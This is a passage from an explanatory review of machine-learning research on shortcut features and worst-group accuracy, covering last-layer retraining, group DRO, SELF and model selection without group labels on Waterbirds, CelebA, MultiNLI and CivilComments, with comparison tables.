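This is good evidence that group DRO and reweighting work mainly by changing how much weight the last layer gives to each feature. Izmailov and colleagues did not test methods that erase easy features or train diverse models, so it remains open whether those methods produce better features.

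Pretraining explains much of the result on Waterbirds. A ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet reached 88.2% with a new last layer, while one trained on Waterbirds from random weights reached only about 56%. The features for recognising birds came mostly from ImageNet, and Izmailov and colleagues advise against using Waterbirds as a main test of feature learning. On CelebA, by contrast, a network trained from random weights reached 86%, almost as high as the pretrained one.

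A better pretrained network helped more than a robust training method. With ConvNeXt Large, a larger and newer network, ordinary training followed by last-layer retraining scored 97.2% on Waterbirds and 92.2% on CelebA.

### When the harder feature is missing

These findings seem to conflict with those of Shah and colleagues, whose networks did not use complex features at all, and with LaBonte and Muthukumar's theorem, in which the shortcut suppresses the intended feature. The results differ partly because Shah and colleagues tested which feature determined the network's answers, and a feature that doesn't affect the answers can still be present in earlier layers.

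Kirichenko and colleagues repeated the stacked-image experiment with networks trained from scratch. The upper image was always a handwritten 0 or 1, and the lower one was another digit, an item of clothing, or a photograph of a car or truck. When the upper digit matched the label in every training image, worst-group accuracy was 0%, but a logistic regression on the networks' features still classified the lower digits and clothing well, though not the photographs. When the upper digit matched in 99% or 95% of images, the regression classified all three almost as accurately as a network trained on the lower image alone.

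The gradient calculation from the cows and camels example shows why a few conflicting examples matter so much. If λ is their share of the data, the gradient on shape, once the background weight has settled, is

4λ(1 − λ)

times its original size. That is 19% with 5% conflicting examples, 4% with 1%, and nothing with none. A small gradient can still teach the network the intended feature if training is long enough, but a gradient that vanishes can't. The XOR theorem likewise covers only cases where the share of conflicting examples shrinks towards zero as the inputs get larger.

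Rarity is only part of the explanation. Networks also seem to need more conflicting examples when the intended feature is harder to learn. Shah and colleagues' networks ignored the slabs even when the simple coordinate was limited to 95% accuracy, and in LaBonte and Muthukumar's simulations, XOR stayed suppressed with 10% conflicting examples. Slabs and XOR are much harder for a network to learn than clothing. In Qiu and colleagues' staircase task, also with 10% conflicting examples, last-layer retraining came within about seven points of networks trained without the correlation.

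### Retraining with fewer labels

Last-layer retraining as described so far needs held-out examples with group labels. LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023), in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, tested how much of this labeled data the method could do without.

They started with group-balanced data and replaced most of the worst-group examples with others from the same class. Keeping a quarter of the worst-group examples still gave, on average, 67% of the gain over ordinary training. They then dropped group labels and balanced only the classes. Averaged over four datasets, this achieved 94% of the worst-group accuracy of group-balanced retraining, compared with 76% without any balancing.

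On CelebA, balancing the classes raised worst-group accuracy from 41.9% to 73.7%. Only 15% of the training images show blond people, and the worst group is blond men. A network retrained on equal numbers of blond and non-blond people will classify more people as blond, including men, so its accuracy on blond men can rise even if it relies on gender as much as before.

*Selective last-layer finetuning* (SELF) compares the fully trained network with a version saved earlier in training and selects the unlabeled held-out examples on which their predictions differ most. It needs class labels only for those examples, and as few as 20 can be enough. The designer doesn't need to know which version relies more on the shortcut, which is an advantage on CivilComments, where worst-group accuracy fell as training went on. Choosing examples by disagreement gave a worst-group accuracy of 79.1% on that dataset,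 compared with 65.8% when choosing those the earlier version got wrong, as Just Train Twice does.

The table compares worst-group accuracy on the two most common benchmarks and shows where each method used group labels. All rows use a pretrained ResNet-50 except the last, which comes from Izmailov and colleagues. LaBonte and colleagues took the figures for Just Train Twice, Correct-n-Contrast and group DRO from earlier papers.

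| Method | Group labels in training | Group labels for choosing settings | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, classes balanced | None | None | 81.9% | 67.2% |
| Last-layer retraining, classes balanced | None | None | 92.6% | 73.7% |
| Just Train Twice | None | Validation set | 85.6% | 75.6% |
| Correct-n-Contrast | None | Validation set | 88.5% | 88.8% |
| SELF | None | Validation set | 93.0% | 83.9% |
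| Last-layer retraining, groups balanced | Half the validation set | Other half | 92.4% | 87.0% |
| Group DRO | Whole training set | Validation set | 90.7% | 90.6% |
| Last-layer retraining, groups balanced, ConvNeXt Large | Validation set | Validation set | 97.2% | 92.2% |

These results date from 2023 or earlier, but Fazla and Hashemi's 2026 method scored in the same range on Waterbirds, at 91.91%. Four of the ResNet-50 rows are within about two points of each other on Waterbirds, so it no longer separates the better methods, though CelebA still does.

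The 92.6% for class-balanced retraining on Waterbirds is less impressive than it looks, because each class in that dataset's validation set appears equally often on land and on water. Retraining on it therefore uses data without the shortcut, with or without group labels. On the other three datasets, the validation set has about the same imbalance as the training set. There, compared with class-balanced ordinary training, retraining gained 6.5 points on CelebA and 19 on CivilComments, and lost 4.5 on MultiNLI. The CelebA gain is only slightly larger than the baseline's standard deviation of 5.6 points over three runs.

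### Choosing a model without group labels

A designer who has no group labels will usually compare models by their accuracy on held-out data that resembles the training data. In Kirichenko and colleagues' comparison, a designer who did this would have rejected every correction, because ordinary training had the highest average accuracy on all four datasets when groups were weighted as in training. Yet its worst-group accuracy was far lower than that of last-layer retraining.

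| Dataset | Ordinary training, average | Ordinary training, worst group | Last-layer retraining, average | Last-layer retraining, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 98.1% | 74.9% | 94.2% | 92.9% |
| CelebA | 95.3% | 46.9% | 91.3% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | 82.8% | 65.9% | 82.1% | 74.7% |
| CivilComments | 92.1% | 55.6% | 87.2% | 70.1% |

Several other studies have found the same kind of conflict. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) collects published examples, including bell-shaped curves in which models with the highest accuracy on familiar data do worse on new data than models with middling accuracy. It also finds inverse correlations on several real datasets and argues that earlier studies missed them because their methods were flawed. Validation accuracy can also fail to show which models will do better on new data. BERT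 models trained with different random seeds scored about the same on MultiNLI but varied widely on HANS, the test of sentence pairs with many shared words.

Izmailov and colleagues retrained dozens of networks with group labels, which corrected the weights in the last layer. After this retraining, the networks with the best average accuracy on Waterbirds and CelebA also had the best worst-group accuracy. Before it, the network with the best worst-group accuracy on CelebA (51%) had an average accuracy of 95.45%, while a larger network averaged 96.2% but did worse on the worst group. Average accuracy therefore seems useful for choosing a pretrained network, but not for deciding how strongly to correct it.

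Some methods lose all their advantage over ordinary training when tuned without group labels. Just Train Twice and Learning from Failure did worse than well-tuned ordinary training on Waterbirds and CelebA when tuned by average accuracy. Margin control kept more of its gain and still beat ordinary training on both datasets when Puli and colleagues tuned it without group labels.

LaBonte and colleagues avoid the choice by tuning nothing. They train a network on 95% of the training data, then retrain its last layer on the remaining 5%, balancing the classes both times. Compared with class-balanced ordinary training on all the data, this raised worst-group accuracy by up to 17 points, improving it on Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments but lowering it on MultiNLI. They cannot explain the gains, since both parts of the data have the same imbalance between groups. They suspect that MultiNLI did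 worse because the network needed the missing 5%, and they advise using the split only when ordinary training does about as well without that 5%. A designer without group labels can check this for average accuracy but not for worst-group accuracy.
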